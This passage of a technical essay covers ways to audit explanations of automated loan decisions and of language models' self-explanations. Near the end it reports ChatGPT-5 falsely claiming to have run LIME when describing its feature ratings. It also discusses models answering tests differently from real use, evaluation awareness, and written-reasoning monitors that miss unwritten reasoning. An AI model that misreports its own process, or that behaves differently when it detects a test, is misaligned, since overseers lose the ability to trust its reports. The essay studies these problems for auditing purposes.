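where f is the model's decision and x′ is a random real case. For a rule that predicts the same decision throughout its region, the local error is one minus the sufficiency described earlier. The rule that people with a stable income and a clean record get the loan had a sufficiency of 0.90, so its local error is 0.10.

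The checker chooses a threshold γ and estimates the share of explanations whose local error is at least γ. The average local error is less informative, because an average of 0.05 could mean that every explanation is wrong on 5% of its region, or that one in ten is wrong on half of its region and the rest have no error.

The size of the regions turns out to matter most. Locality is the smallest share of real cases covered by any one explanation's region.

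### The split-sample audit

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's procedure divides the sample into a small part, whose explanations the checker tests, and a large part that serves as evidence:

1. For each explanation in the small part, find all the cases in the large part that fall within its region.
2. If there are fewer than k of them, skip the explanation.
3. Otherwise, count how often the explanation's rule contradicts the model's decision, and flag the explanation if this happens in more than a share γ of the cases.
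4. Report the flagged explanations as a share of those not skipped.

Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of cases needed is at most proportional to

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Here λ is the locality, ε₂ is the permitted error in the final share, and ε₁ is the relative margin around γ within which the checker may misclassify a local error.

With γ = 0.10, ε₁ = 0.5, ε₂ = 0.10 and 95% confidence, the checker tries to separate explanations with a local error above 0.15 from those below 0.05, and may classify those in between either way. With the constants in the proof, the checker tests about 33,400 explanations and needs about 2,100 other cases in each region. If every region covers at least a tenth of all cases, 400,000 cases are enough in total. If the smallest region covers only 1%, the total is 3.7 million.

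Someone who wants to check only her own explanation needs less data. For an error margin of 0.05, she needs the usual 738 cases, all from her region. If the region covers 1% of applicants, that requires a record of about 73,800 applications.

With enough data, checkers will rarely skip an explanation in the second step, but with less data they will skip those with the smallest regions. If these are also the false ones, the final share will be misleadingly low. Checkers should therefore always report how many explanations they skipped.

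### Why small regions are hard to audit

If the sample contains only one other case per region, the checker can't estimate any single local error, and combining the weak evidence from thousands of regions doesn't always work.

Suppose every explanation at one bank is wrong for 10% of its region, while at a second bank half the explanations are perfect and the other half are wrong for 20% of their regions. With γ = 0.15, none of the first bank's explanations is unacceptable and half of the second bank's are. But a checker who sees one other case per region finds a contradiction 10% of the time at either bank. The checker needs at least two other cases in the same region to tell the banks apart, because two cases will both contradict the explanation 1% of the time at the first bank and 2% of the time at the second.

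Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's proof extends this idea. They construct two families of models whose local errors have the same average, the same average square, and so on up to a high power. A sample with too few cases in every region then contains no information about which family the model comes from. It follows that for any auditing method there are a model and a set of explanations on which it fails at least a third of the time, if the number of cases n is no more than

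c₀ / ( ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

where ε is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, this grows roughly as 1/λ, as the upper bound does.

The formula shows how the required sample size grows, but it is a poor guide to the actual number. With ε = 0.02 and a locality of 1 in 10,000, the constants in the proof rule out success only for samples of up to about 44 cases. At a locality of 1 in a billion, they rule it out only for samples of up to about 700,000. The procedure described above would need vastly more cases at either locality, and the theorems don't establish where the true requirement lies between these limits.

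### The concentric spheres

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an artificial example as part of their answer to how small the regions are in practice. All cases lie on three concentric spheres. The model gives one label to cases on the inner and outer spheres and the other label to those on the middle sphere. An explanation consists of a ball around the case and a linear rule, which separates the two labels with a flat boundary. In two dimensions, the spheres are circles and the boundary is a straight line.

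A flat boundary can follow a curved surface only over a small patch. If the ball is larger than that, the boundary cuts across the spheres and mislabels many of the cases. If the ball is small enough, it contains hardly any cases, because in many dimensions a small patch holds only a minute share of a sphere's surface. For a case on the outer sphere and d features, where d is at least 5, the theorem says that any such explanation either has a local error of at least 1/6 or covers at most

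3^(1 − d)

of all cases. With five features this is one case in 81. With 20 features it is 1/3¹⁹, or about one in 1.2 billion, so even a record of every adult in Europe would probably contain nobody else in the region.

However, the example is extreme. With 20 features, the outer sphere is larger than the middle one by less than a millionth of its radius, and the gap between the middle and inner spheres is under two trillionths. Few real models can depend on differences that small. The example proves that accurate linear explanations can be impossible to audit, but doesn't show that they usually are.

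For real methods, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg offer arguments instead of measurements. They argue that a heat map is so specific to one photograph that the linear rule behind it is unlikely to work for any other natural image. This argument is convincing for images, but they accept that for tables with few features, the rules produced by Anchors can be both useful and auditable. In the experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues described earlier, an Anchors rule covered 1,690 people in the test data even at the strictest setting, more than twice the 738 needed for a decent estimate.

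### How far the result reaches

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's own auditing procedure succeeds when the regions are large enough, so their conclusion that groups of users are "never in the position to audit explanations" is too strong. Their lower bound is also a worst case. It shows that every auditing method fails for some model and some explanations, but an actual bank's model and explanations may be nothing like these. In the proof's construction, some explanations even contradict the decision they are meant to explain, which an applicant would notice immediately.

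The lower bound requires data with at least one continuous feature, so it doesn't apply to the loan model, which has four yes/no features. The framework also needs explicit regions, which explanations sometimes leave unstated. It doesn't fit Shapley values, because they come with neither a region nor a rule for predicting other decisions. The bounds also don't apply to a checker who can choose the inputs. Small regions are much less of a problem for that checker, who can submit as many cases from the region as they need.

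A successful audit also has limits. The rule about stable income and a clean record has a local error of 0.10, so it passes at γ = 0.15, but everyone it is wrong about lives outside the favoured postcodes. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe a low local error as necessary for trust, but not sufficient.

### Matched pairs of realistic cases

An incoherent pair is strong evidence. A checker who can submit applications can look for one with the targeted queries described earlier, as long as both versions of the application are realistic. This method uses only the decisions, so a misleading explanation can't affect it. Civil-rights groups test bouncers in much the same way, by sending people who differ only in skin colour.

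Le Merrer and Trédan measured how often such pairs receive different decisions. They trained 30 small neural networks on the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 customers and 24 features, and treated four features as ones a bank would want to hide. They took 50 customers at a time and replaced each one's values for these features with those of the other 49. The last column of the table is calculated from their averages.

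| Features replaced | Pairs with different decisions | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Sex and personal status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Foreigner status | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

(The paper gives higher numbers of pairs, between 160 and 2,555, which don't follow from these averages.)

Replacing one feature with a random value changed the decision more often, in 8.09% of cases. But random values also create unrealistic customers, whom a provider might recognise as tests. Realistic values are safer, although the checker needs more pairs.

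A checker can use fewer pairs by choosing applicants near the approval threshold. In the loan example, a favoured postcode changes the decision only for people with both a stable income and a clean record, who score 0.50 without it and 0.75 with it. Everyone else scores 0.10 or 0.35 and is refused either way, so pairs built from their applications would never reveal that the bank uses postcodes.

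*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows that honest explanations from the provider can sometimes speed up the search. If a model is linear, one counterfactual (the nearest input with the opposite decision) is enough to tell whether the model uses a feature, because it differs from the original input in every feature that has a non-zero weight. Without explanations, the checker has to try random pairs, and needs 59 of them for a 95% chance of finding a difference if 5% of pairs receive different decisions. But the shortcut assumes that the provider is truthful. A checker can easily confirm that a suggested change reverses the decision, but can't easily confirm that no smaller change would.

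If the two decisions match in all of 107 random pairs, the checker can be 99% confident that the feature changes fewer than about 4.25% of decisions among such pairs. Those changes may still matter a lot to the people affected. If the decisions in a pair differ, the checker should repeat both queries, in case the model gives random answers or changed between the two queries.

Many outsiders can't submit invented applications to a bank. They can look for matched pairs among real applicants, but such pairs become scarce as the number of features grows. It is easy to find two people who agree on three yes/no features, but there may be no two who agree on 23 and differ on a 24th.

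### Comparing test answers with real decisions

All these checks assume that the checker's queries reach the model that decides real cases. Researchers have shown that models can answer test queries differently from real cases, as Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) recount in *ExpProof*.

A checker can look for this by collecting past decisions, submitting the same inputs as test queries and comparing the answers. If 5% of the answers differ from the original decisions, 59 random cases are again enough for a 95% chance of finding a mismatch. The past decisions should come from the applicants, because a provider that wanted to mislead the checker could edit its log.

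A mismatch may have an innocent cause, since the bank may have updated the model or a clerk may have overruled it. The checker should use recent decisions and ask which version of the model was used and whether anyone changed the decisions manually. Agreement is also limited evidence because it covers only real applications. One application in a matched pair is usually invented, so there is no past decision to compare it with. If the record contains a real applicant who closely resembles the invented one, the checker should compare those two decisions as well.

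### Proving that an explanation came from the committed model

Cryptography offers a way to check an explanation without collecting other people's cases. In ExpProof, a system by Yadav and colleagues, the bank commits to a model before receiving any applications by publishing a short string computed from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank can't later claim it was computed from different ones.

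When a customer applies, the bank sends a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the customer verify, without seeing the model's weights, that the bank ran LIME correctly, with the agreed settings, on the weights it committed to.

Without a safeguard, a bank could keep drawing new random samples for LIME until it liked the explanation. In ExpProof, the bank commits to one random number in advance and the customer sends another. The sum of the two determines the samples, so neither side can choose them. The proof establishes only that the bank's coefficients are close enough to the best-fitting ones, which takes much less computation than repeating LIME's search for them.

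Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets about income and credit, with 300 samples per explanation. Generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, checking it took about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was at most about 13 kilobytes. They also tried a variant for customers far from the approval threshold. LIME provides little information about such a customer's decision if all the nearby inputs get the same decision, so the variant first looks for a close input with the opposite decision and explains that instead. Proofs for this variant took almost five minutes to generate.

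This overhead is acceptable for a loan decision, but the models were tiny. The neural networks had two hidden layers of 16 units each (fewer than 700 weights), and the random forests had five or six trees. A proof has to cover the model's output for every sample, so proofs for much larger models would presumably require far more computation. Converting the networks to the number format the proof requires also reduced their accuracy by about 1%.

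The more basic limit is that the proof shows only that the explanation was calculated correctly, not that it is faithful to the model. LIME's output depends on its settings, and in the loan example the weighting alone decides whether the postcode comes first. Before committing to its settings, a bank could choose ones that produce the more convenient ranking and still prove that every explanation was calculated correctly. A regulator or another independent party should therefore choose the settings. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that their system can't detect a model trained to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations. Detecting one would also require a proof about the training.

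### Giving an auditor access to the model

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see a third-party auditor with more access as the only way forward, although they leave open how much access the auditor needs. An auditor who holds the weights can run millions of matched pairs and perturbation tests without rate limits and without revealing what they are looking for. The provider can still keep its model secret from competitors and customers, but customers then have to trust the auditor.

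An auditor still learns only about the weights they receive. A commitment would be useful even if nobody proves individual explanations, because the auditor can check that the weights match the published string. If the bank also proves that each decision came from the committed model, the auditor's findings apply to the customers' actual decisions. ExpProof can't detect a biased model that gives innocent explanations. The auditor could look for one, though no known test is certain to find it.

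### Legal rights and trade secrets

Providers often refuse access on the grounds that the model is a trade secret, but European law limits this defence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. When Bordt and colleagues reviewed the law in 2022, it was unclear how much explanation this required, and they expected the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to decide.

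The court did so in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. The court suggests that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

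The word "actually" matters because even a plausible explanation wouldn't meet this standard if it described a harmless model that the bank never used. In the Austrian case, the result Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer may have differed from the one its profiling actually produced. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* that the customer's right to information covers such a discrepancy. The court's suggestion about different data amounts to giving the applicant a counterfactual, so it also favours explanations that a checker can test.

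Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a further right to an explanation of the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision and of the main elements of that decision.

The court rejected national rules that automatically deny access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much the person may see. If that information includes the model, the authority could test it on its own matched pairs, and the applicant could learn whether her postcode mattered without seeing the weights.

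## Checking what proprietary language models say about their own answers

A bank can also leave its loan decisions to a proprietary language model. It sends a description of the applicant to the company that runs the model and gets back a decision with a reason in ordinary English. Neither the bank nor the applicant can see the model's weights, but anyone with access to the model can test the reason by sending another description.

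A language model's explanation of its own answer is harder to test than an attribution. A query can contradict the explanation only if it implies something about other cases. The same prompt may also get a different answer next time, and the service often returns only text, without the probabilities that would show how close the decision was.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Suppose the model refuses an applicant and explains that "her employment history is too short". If short employment decided the case, the same description with ten years in the job should get an approval. If the explanation states a general rule, the model should also refuse other applicants with short employment. Because the explanation leaves out the postcode, it suggests that a different postcode alone wouldn't have helped. The checker should write down which of these predictions they are testing before seeing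 any answers.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) reviews several ways of deriving such predictions. Atanasova and colleagues trained a helper model to insert words that change a model's answer, and counted the explanation of the new answer as unfaithful if it didn't mention those words. They also turned the stated reasons into a new question, which should get the same answer as the original. Turpin and colleagues added a hint, such as a remark that the user favours answer A, and checked whether explanations mentioned the hint when it had changed the answer.

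All of these tests can go wrong. The first checks for the exact words that were inserted, so it can miss an explanation that paraphrases them. The test with reconstructed questions depends on hand-written rules for each dataset, and it failed up to 14% of explanations on one dataset and up to 40% on another. If a model doesn't recognise a hint as a hint, we can hardly expect its explanation to mention one.

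### Measuring the noise first

Before changing the prompt, the checker should send it many times. If the model approves the applicant in 90% of runs, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A checker who asked once about the original application and once about a changed one could easily mistake such a disagreement for an effect of the change.

The checker can solve this problem by running each version several times. Suppose the model approves the original in 18 of 20 runs and the changed version in 9 of 20. If the change had no effect, a gap this large would occur in about six tests out of a thousand. If the model instead approved the changed version 14 times, the smaller gap would occur by chance in nearly a quarter of tests, so the checker would need more runs. Some services let users set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its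 words. Setting it to zero reduces the variation, but applicants may be getting their decisions at another setting.

*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that spacing, capital letters or a single missing comma can change a language model's answer. As a control, the checker should therefore send a few versions that state the same facts in different words. If rewording changes the decision as often as changing the postcode does, the test provides no evidence that the postcode matters.

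### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Checking one prediction at a time is slow, and a person has to interpret every explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, ICML 2026) gives this work to a second language model, the predictor. The predictor is given a case, the first model's answer to it and a slightly different case, and predicts the first model's answer to the second case. It does this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. If the explanation reveals how the first model decides, the predictor should be right more often with it.

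Accuracy has less room to rise when it is already high, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible. The result is the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 0.30, so the explanations removed a net 30% of the predictor's errors. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

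Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven tabular datasets. The questions included whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave and whether a person earns more than $50,000. A template turned each row of data into a short description. Outside the moral dilemmas, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, and both came from the dataset, which avoids impossible descriptions such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. Not all the cases were real people, since the employee records are synthetic and a program generated the moral dilemmas. Five models served as predictors, and the accuracies below are averages over them.

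| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 0.36 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 0.35 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 0.31 | 5.8% |
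| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 | 7.8% |

(The last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.)

All 18 models had a positive overall score, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Scores mostly rose with size in the Qwen family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. Scores varied more between datasets than between models, from an average of 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so the predictors would have done better without its explanations.

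The Qwen 3 models have open reasoning traces, and the explanations they wrote for the user scored higher than those traces, which were over five times as long. This result is encouraging for outsiders, who often see only the explanation from a proprietary model.

Noise limits the score, because nobody can reliably predict an answer that varies from run to run. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit by running two models repeatedly and scoring a hypothetical predictor that always gives each model's most common answer. It would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. These figures imply that it would still be wrong about 6% of the time for Qwen. The actual predictors were wrong about 19% of the time when given explanations, so noise may explain about a third of those errors.

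Repeating the test on one model takes many pairs. Suppose the explanations correct 10% of the predictions and make another 4% wrong, which gives the rise from 80% to 86%. With 580 pairs, the margin of error on the gain is about three percentage points at 95% confidence, so the true NSG could be from roughly 0.15 to 0.45. Narrowing this range to between 0.25 and 0.35 takes about 5,200 pairs. The score therefore describes a model's explanations in general and can't be used to tell whether one applicant's letter is true.

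### Where the gain comes from

An explanation might help the predictor without revealing anything about the model. Mayne and colleagues found that predictors without explanations expected the answer to change too often. As the predictor, Qwen 3 32B wrongly expected a change in 38.8% of the pairs where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 20.4%. If the answer stayed the same in about 65% of all pairs, this improvement alone would account for its whole gain of 11.9 points. Any text that makes the first answer look well founded could have this effect. A checker should therefore calculate the gain separately for pairs in which the answer changed, since those are the ones that matter to a refused applicant.

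To test whether an explanation's source matters, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet's stressed her low salary and entry-level job, given her age and degree. In the changed case, she had a higher degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer in the changed case when they read its own explanation, and got it wrong when they read the other model's.

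On average the difference was much smaller:

| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The advantage is statistically significant in every family, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But it is small, since explanations by other models achieved 88% to 95% of the score. Any capable model could therefore have written explanations that provide most of the gain. The rest doesn't necessarily require introspection. A model that associates low pay with resignations will probably mention low pay in its explanations and respond to it in its answers, even if it has no access to how it reached any particular answer.

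A false explanation can also score well. Suppose the loan decision is an approval at a threshold of 0.60, and the applicant has all four features. Ten other applications differ from hers in one or two features, and the bank refuses all of them except the one where short employment is the only change. Without an explanation, a hypothetical predictor predicts a refusal only when two features change, and is right in seven of the ten cases. Given the explanation that she got the loan for her stable income and clean record, it predicts a refusal whenever either of these changes, and is right in eight. The concealing explanation therefore has an NSG of 0.33, close to the best scores in the study. Both remaining errors involve a changed postcode, so the checker would discover the concealment by looking at what the errors have in common.

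### When explanations mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the answer wrong after reading it. The rate was about 6% to 9% for the proprietary models they list. "Misleading" is a slightly strong word, because the definition doesn't require that the predictors did better without the explanation. Some of these cases are probably also noise, since the model may have given an answer it rarely gives.

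In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it is generally better to stay on course than to swerve into people. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, and its first explanation cited a principle of not actively harming others.

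The principle evidently didn't determine both answers, but we can't conclude that gender did, because each model answered each question only once. A checker should ask each version many times, say 20. If GPT-5.2 nearly always continues when men are in the car and nearly always swerves when women are, gender matters. If it chooses each option about half the time in both versions, gender may be irrelevant. The stated principle would still fail to explain the answers, since following it would produce the same choice every time.

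An explanation can also honestly describe a choice as random. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily because it had to choose. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't assess such explanations, because one answer per question doesn't show how often the model would choose differently.

Mayne and colleagues also checked which changed features were associated with highly misleading explanations. In the income questions, the risk was higher when education or occupation had changed, while changes to race, sex or age had almost no effect. In a question about breast cancer, the risk was 83% higher when radiation therapy had changed. They conclude that misleading explanations mostly reflect models' difficulty in describing how they weigh relevant facts, and generally don't conceal social bias.

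This is reasonable as a statement about averages, but individual cases can look different. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white female manager who had never married earned over $50,000, and its explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status. It predicted that an otherwise identical manager who was Black and divorced earned less. Because two features changed at once, the pair doesn't show which one mattered. A checker can easily find out by changing one feature at a time and repeating each run.

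### Attributions from text answers

A checker can also compute a reference attribution for a language model, even if the service returns only text. The features can be words, sentences or the fields of a form. The checker removes or replaces some of them, asks the same question again, and uses the share of runs that give a particular answer in place of a score.

Suppose a language model approves the applicant in 75% of runs, and in 50% when only the postcode changes. The postcode's attribution by single-feature removal is then 0.25, as in the original loan model. But with 20 runs of each version, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 0.29, so the checker can't distinguish this attribution from zero. With 100 runs of each, the margin falls to 0.13. At that rate, five versions of the application would take 500 queries, and the 16 versions needed for exact Shapley values would take 1,600.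 Checks that need the model's score for its answer, such as ICE, can use the share of runs that end in approval instead, with a similar number of queries.

The choice of replacement also matters here. If the checker deletes the sentence about employment, the model may treat the applicant as unemployed. Replacing "two years" with "ten years" keeps the application normal and more clearly tests whether length of employment affects the answer.

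*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) used two methods of this kind, LEMON and CERTA. LEMON adapts LIME. CERTA needs only yes-or-no answers. It finds another real record that gets the opposite answer, copies its values into the original a few at a time, and notes when the answer flips. A field's attribution is the share of flips in which that field had changed.

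### Self-explanations in entity resolution

Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether two shops' listings refer to the same camera. Teofili and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B do this on ten datasets, including three new synthetic ones that the models can't have seen in training. With each answer, the model had to rate the importance of every feature and suggest a change that would reverse the answer. The researchers asked for these ratings and changes directly, asked for step-by-step reasoning first, or included ten worked examples in the prompt.

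The suggested changes are the easiest part to test. When a model said which changes to whole fields would have reversed its answer, on average between 63% and 81% of them did. Changes found by the external methods CERTA and MINUN worked in 82% to 100% of cases, but largely because these methods query the model until they find a change that reverses the answer. This makes them a good way to find true counterfactuals, but it also gives them more information than the model's own explanations draw on, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable.

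Teofili and colleagues checked the importance ratings with a deletion test on the model's performance, in which a smaller area under the curve is better. The models' own ratings scored between 0.15 and 0.32 for whole fields and between 0.13 and 0.31 for words, while LEMON and CERTA scored below 0.1. The difference was significant in every comparison, though the test favours methods that compute their attributions by removing or replacing features.

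Another problem is that the performance measure, F1 (an average of precision and recall), compares the model's answers with the correct answers rather than with its original ones. When the original answer was wrong, removing the feature that caused it may make the answer right, and the test then counts an accurate explanation as a bad one. This matters most where a model made many mistakes, as Llama did with watches (F1 of 0.59). To measure fidelity, a checker should count how often the original answer changes.

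The models' ratings also depended on the prompt. Teofili and colleagues compared the rankings from different prompts by Kendall's tau, the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5, so about 80% of pairs kept their order. Rankings of fields and rankings of the words inside those fields were often almost uncorrelated, even when they came from the same model.

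When Teofili and colleagues asked how the models had computed their ratings, ChatGPT-5 mostly answered that it had run LIME, and gave formulas. It couldn't have done so, because LIME requires many separate queries. In some answers it admitted that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb and said it hadn't run the full algorithm. Llama gave different accounts for different records. The sample is small, with 20 answers per model, but it shows why a checker shouldn't treat a model's account of how it reached an explanation as evidence for that explanation.

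External attributions are expensive, so the study also proposes a cheaper method, ELLMER, which limits LEMON's or CERTA's search to the features that a model rates highest under the three prompts. The results were nearly as good as those of a full search. The paper reports that this cuts the cost by up to a factor of ten in one place and by a factor of ten to a hundred in another. The method seems sensible if the explanations contain honest mistakes. It would be a poor choice if an explanation concealed the model's use of a feature such as the postcode, because a search limited to the features the explanation names might never test it.

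### Self-consistency and inner workings

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests like these measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare some of a model's outputs with others. A model could produce its answers by one internal process and its explanations by another, and the two could still agree on every case tested. In their view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and nobody can judge whether a self-explanation is faithful without examining the model's internals. They also compared existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks and found that the tests gave different results for the same models and data.

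Their argument is correct about explanations that describe a process. If a model writes that it first considered the applicant's income and then her record, no set of answers can prove that it did. But an applicant usually wants to know what would have changed the decision, and the model's answers are the right evidence for that. Using the explanation to predict the model's answers to new cases also tests more than whether two statements are consistent, because it compares the explanation with decisions the model hadn't yet made.

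An explanation can be truthful even if the model isn't self-consistent. If an explanation correctly describes a choice as arbitrary, we should expect the model to choose differently on other runs.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP as a step towards examining a model's internals. It uses Shapley values to calculate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then measures how similar the two sets of contributions are. The method needs the probability of each next word, so an outsider often can't use it on a proprietary model. It still compares outputs under altered inputs. In the tests with planted facts described earlier, it mostly performed close to chance.

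### Assumptions that may not fit language models

The July 2026 position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that perturbation tests rest on three assumptions that fail for self-explanations. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, which is hard to apply when even a single model varies between runs. The second is that similar inputs get similar decisions only if the reasoning is similar, but tiny changes in wording can alter an answer. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, but a language model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. For example, it may still call a review positive after every word of praise has been removed.

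Repeated runs and harmless rewordings measure the first two problems. The third is more complicated. As the paper points out, if an explanation credits certain words and the answer stays the same without them, that can count as evidence against the explanation. But the model may also have inferred the missing content from the rest of the text, so the checker should replace the words with others that clearly point the other way. If "wonderful" becomes "dreadful" and the model still labels the review positive, inferred content no longer explains the unchanged answer.

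The paper also argues that a model has no access to the process that generated its answer, and that asking for an explanation can change the answer. The checker can test the second claim by comparing how often the model approves an application with and without the request for an explanation. The paper contains no experiments and deliberately leaves out simulatability, so it is not a direct argument against NSG.

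### The predictor's own knowledge

NSG depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains its answer by comparing their weights. To predict whether the same model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the predictor has to know what weight the model would give a dollar bill, and the explanation doesn't help with that, so they use only similar cases. In a separate experiment, NSG fell steadily as the cases became less similar.

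NSG depends on the predictor, even when the cases are similar. With Qwen 3 32B as the predictor, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 0.34. With Gemini 3 Flash, it rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 0.23. The comparison is rough, since Gemini predicted only about a sixth as many pairs. An NSG of 0.30 can therefore be interpreted only if the checker also names the predictor and the cases. The predictors mostly agreed on how to rank the 18 models, with a coefficient of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the individual scores.

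A predictor may also favour explanations from models in its own family. Gemma 3 27B seemed to do so, although the OpenAI predictors did not. A checker can avoid the problem by choosing predictors from other families.

### What developers report

Developers also find fidelity hard to measure, even though they have better access to their models than any outside checker. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model in 2025, Anthropic wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues quote this sentence as a reason for developing NSG.

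Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises that it is being tested, and introduces more detailed measurements of this awareness. The card adds that the model doesn't always put it into words. Evaluation awareness can affect outside checks too, because a model that recognises a test may answer or explain differently than it would in real use. Mayne and colleagues found only six clear signs of awareness in over 145,000 explanations, though searching the text can't reveal awareness that the models didn't express. Four of the six came from Gemini 3 Pro, which recognised a well-known diabetes dataset.

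*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, applies the same point to the developer's own monitoring. It argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. It adds that the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.
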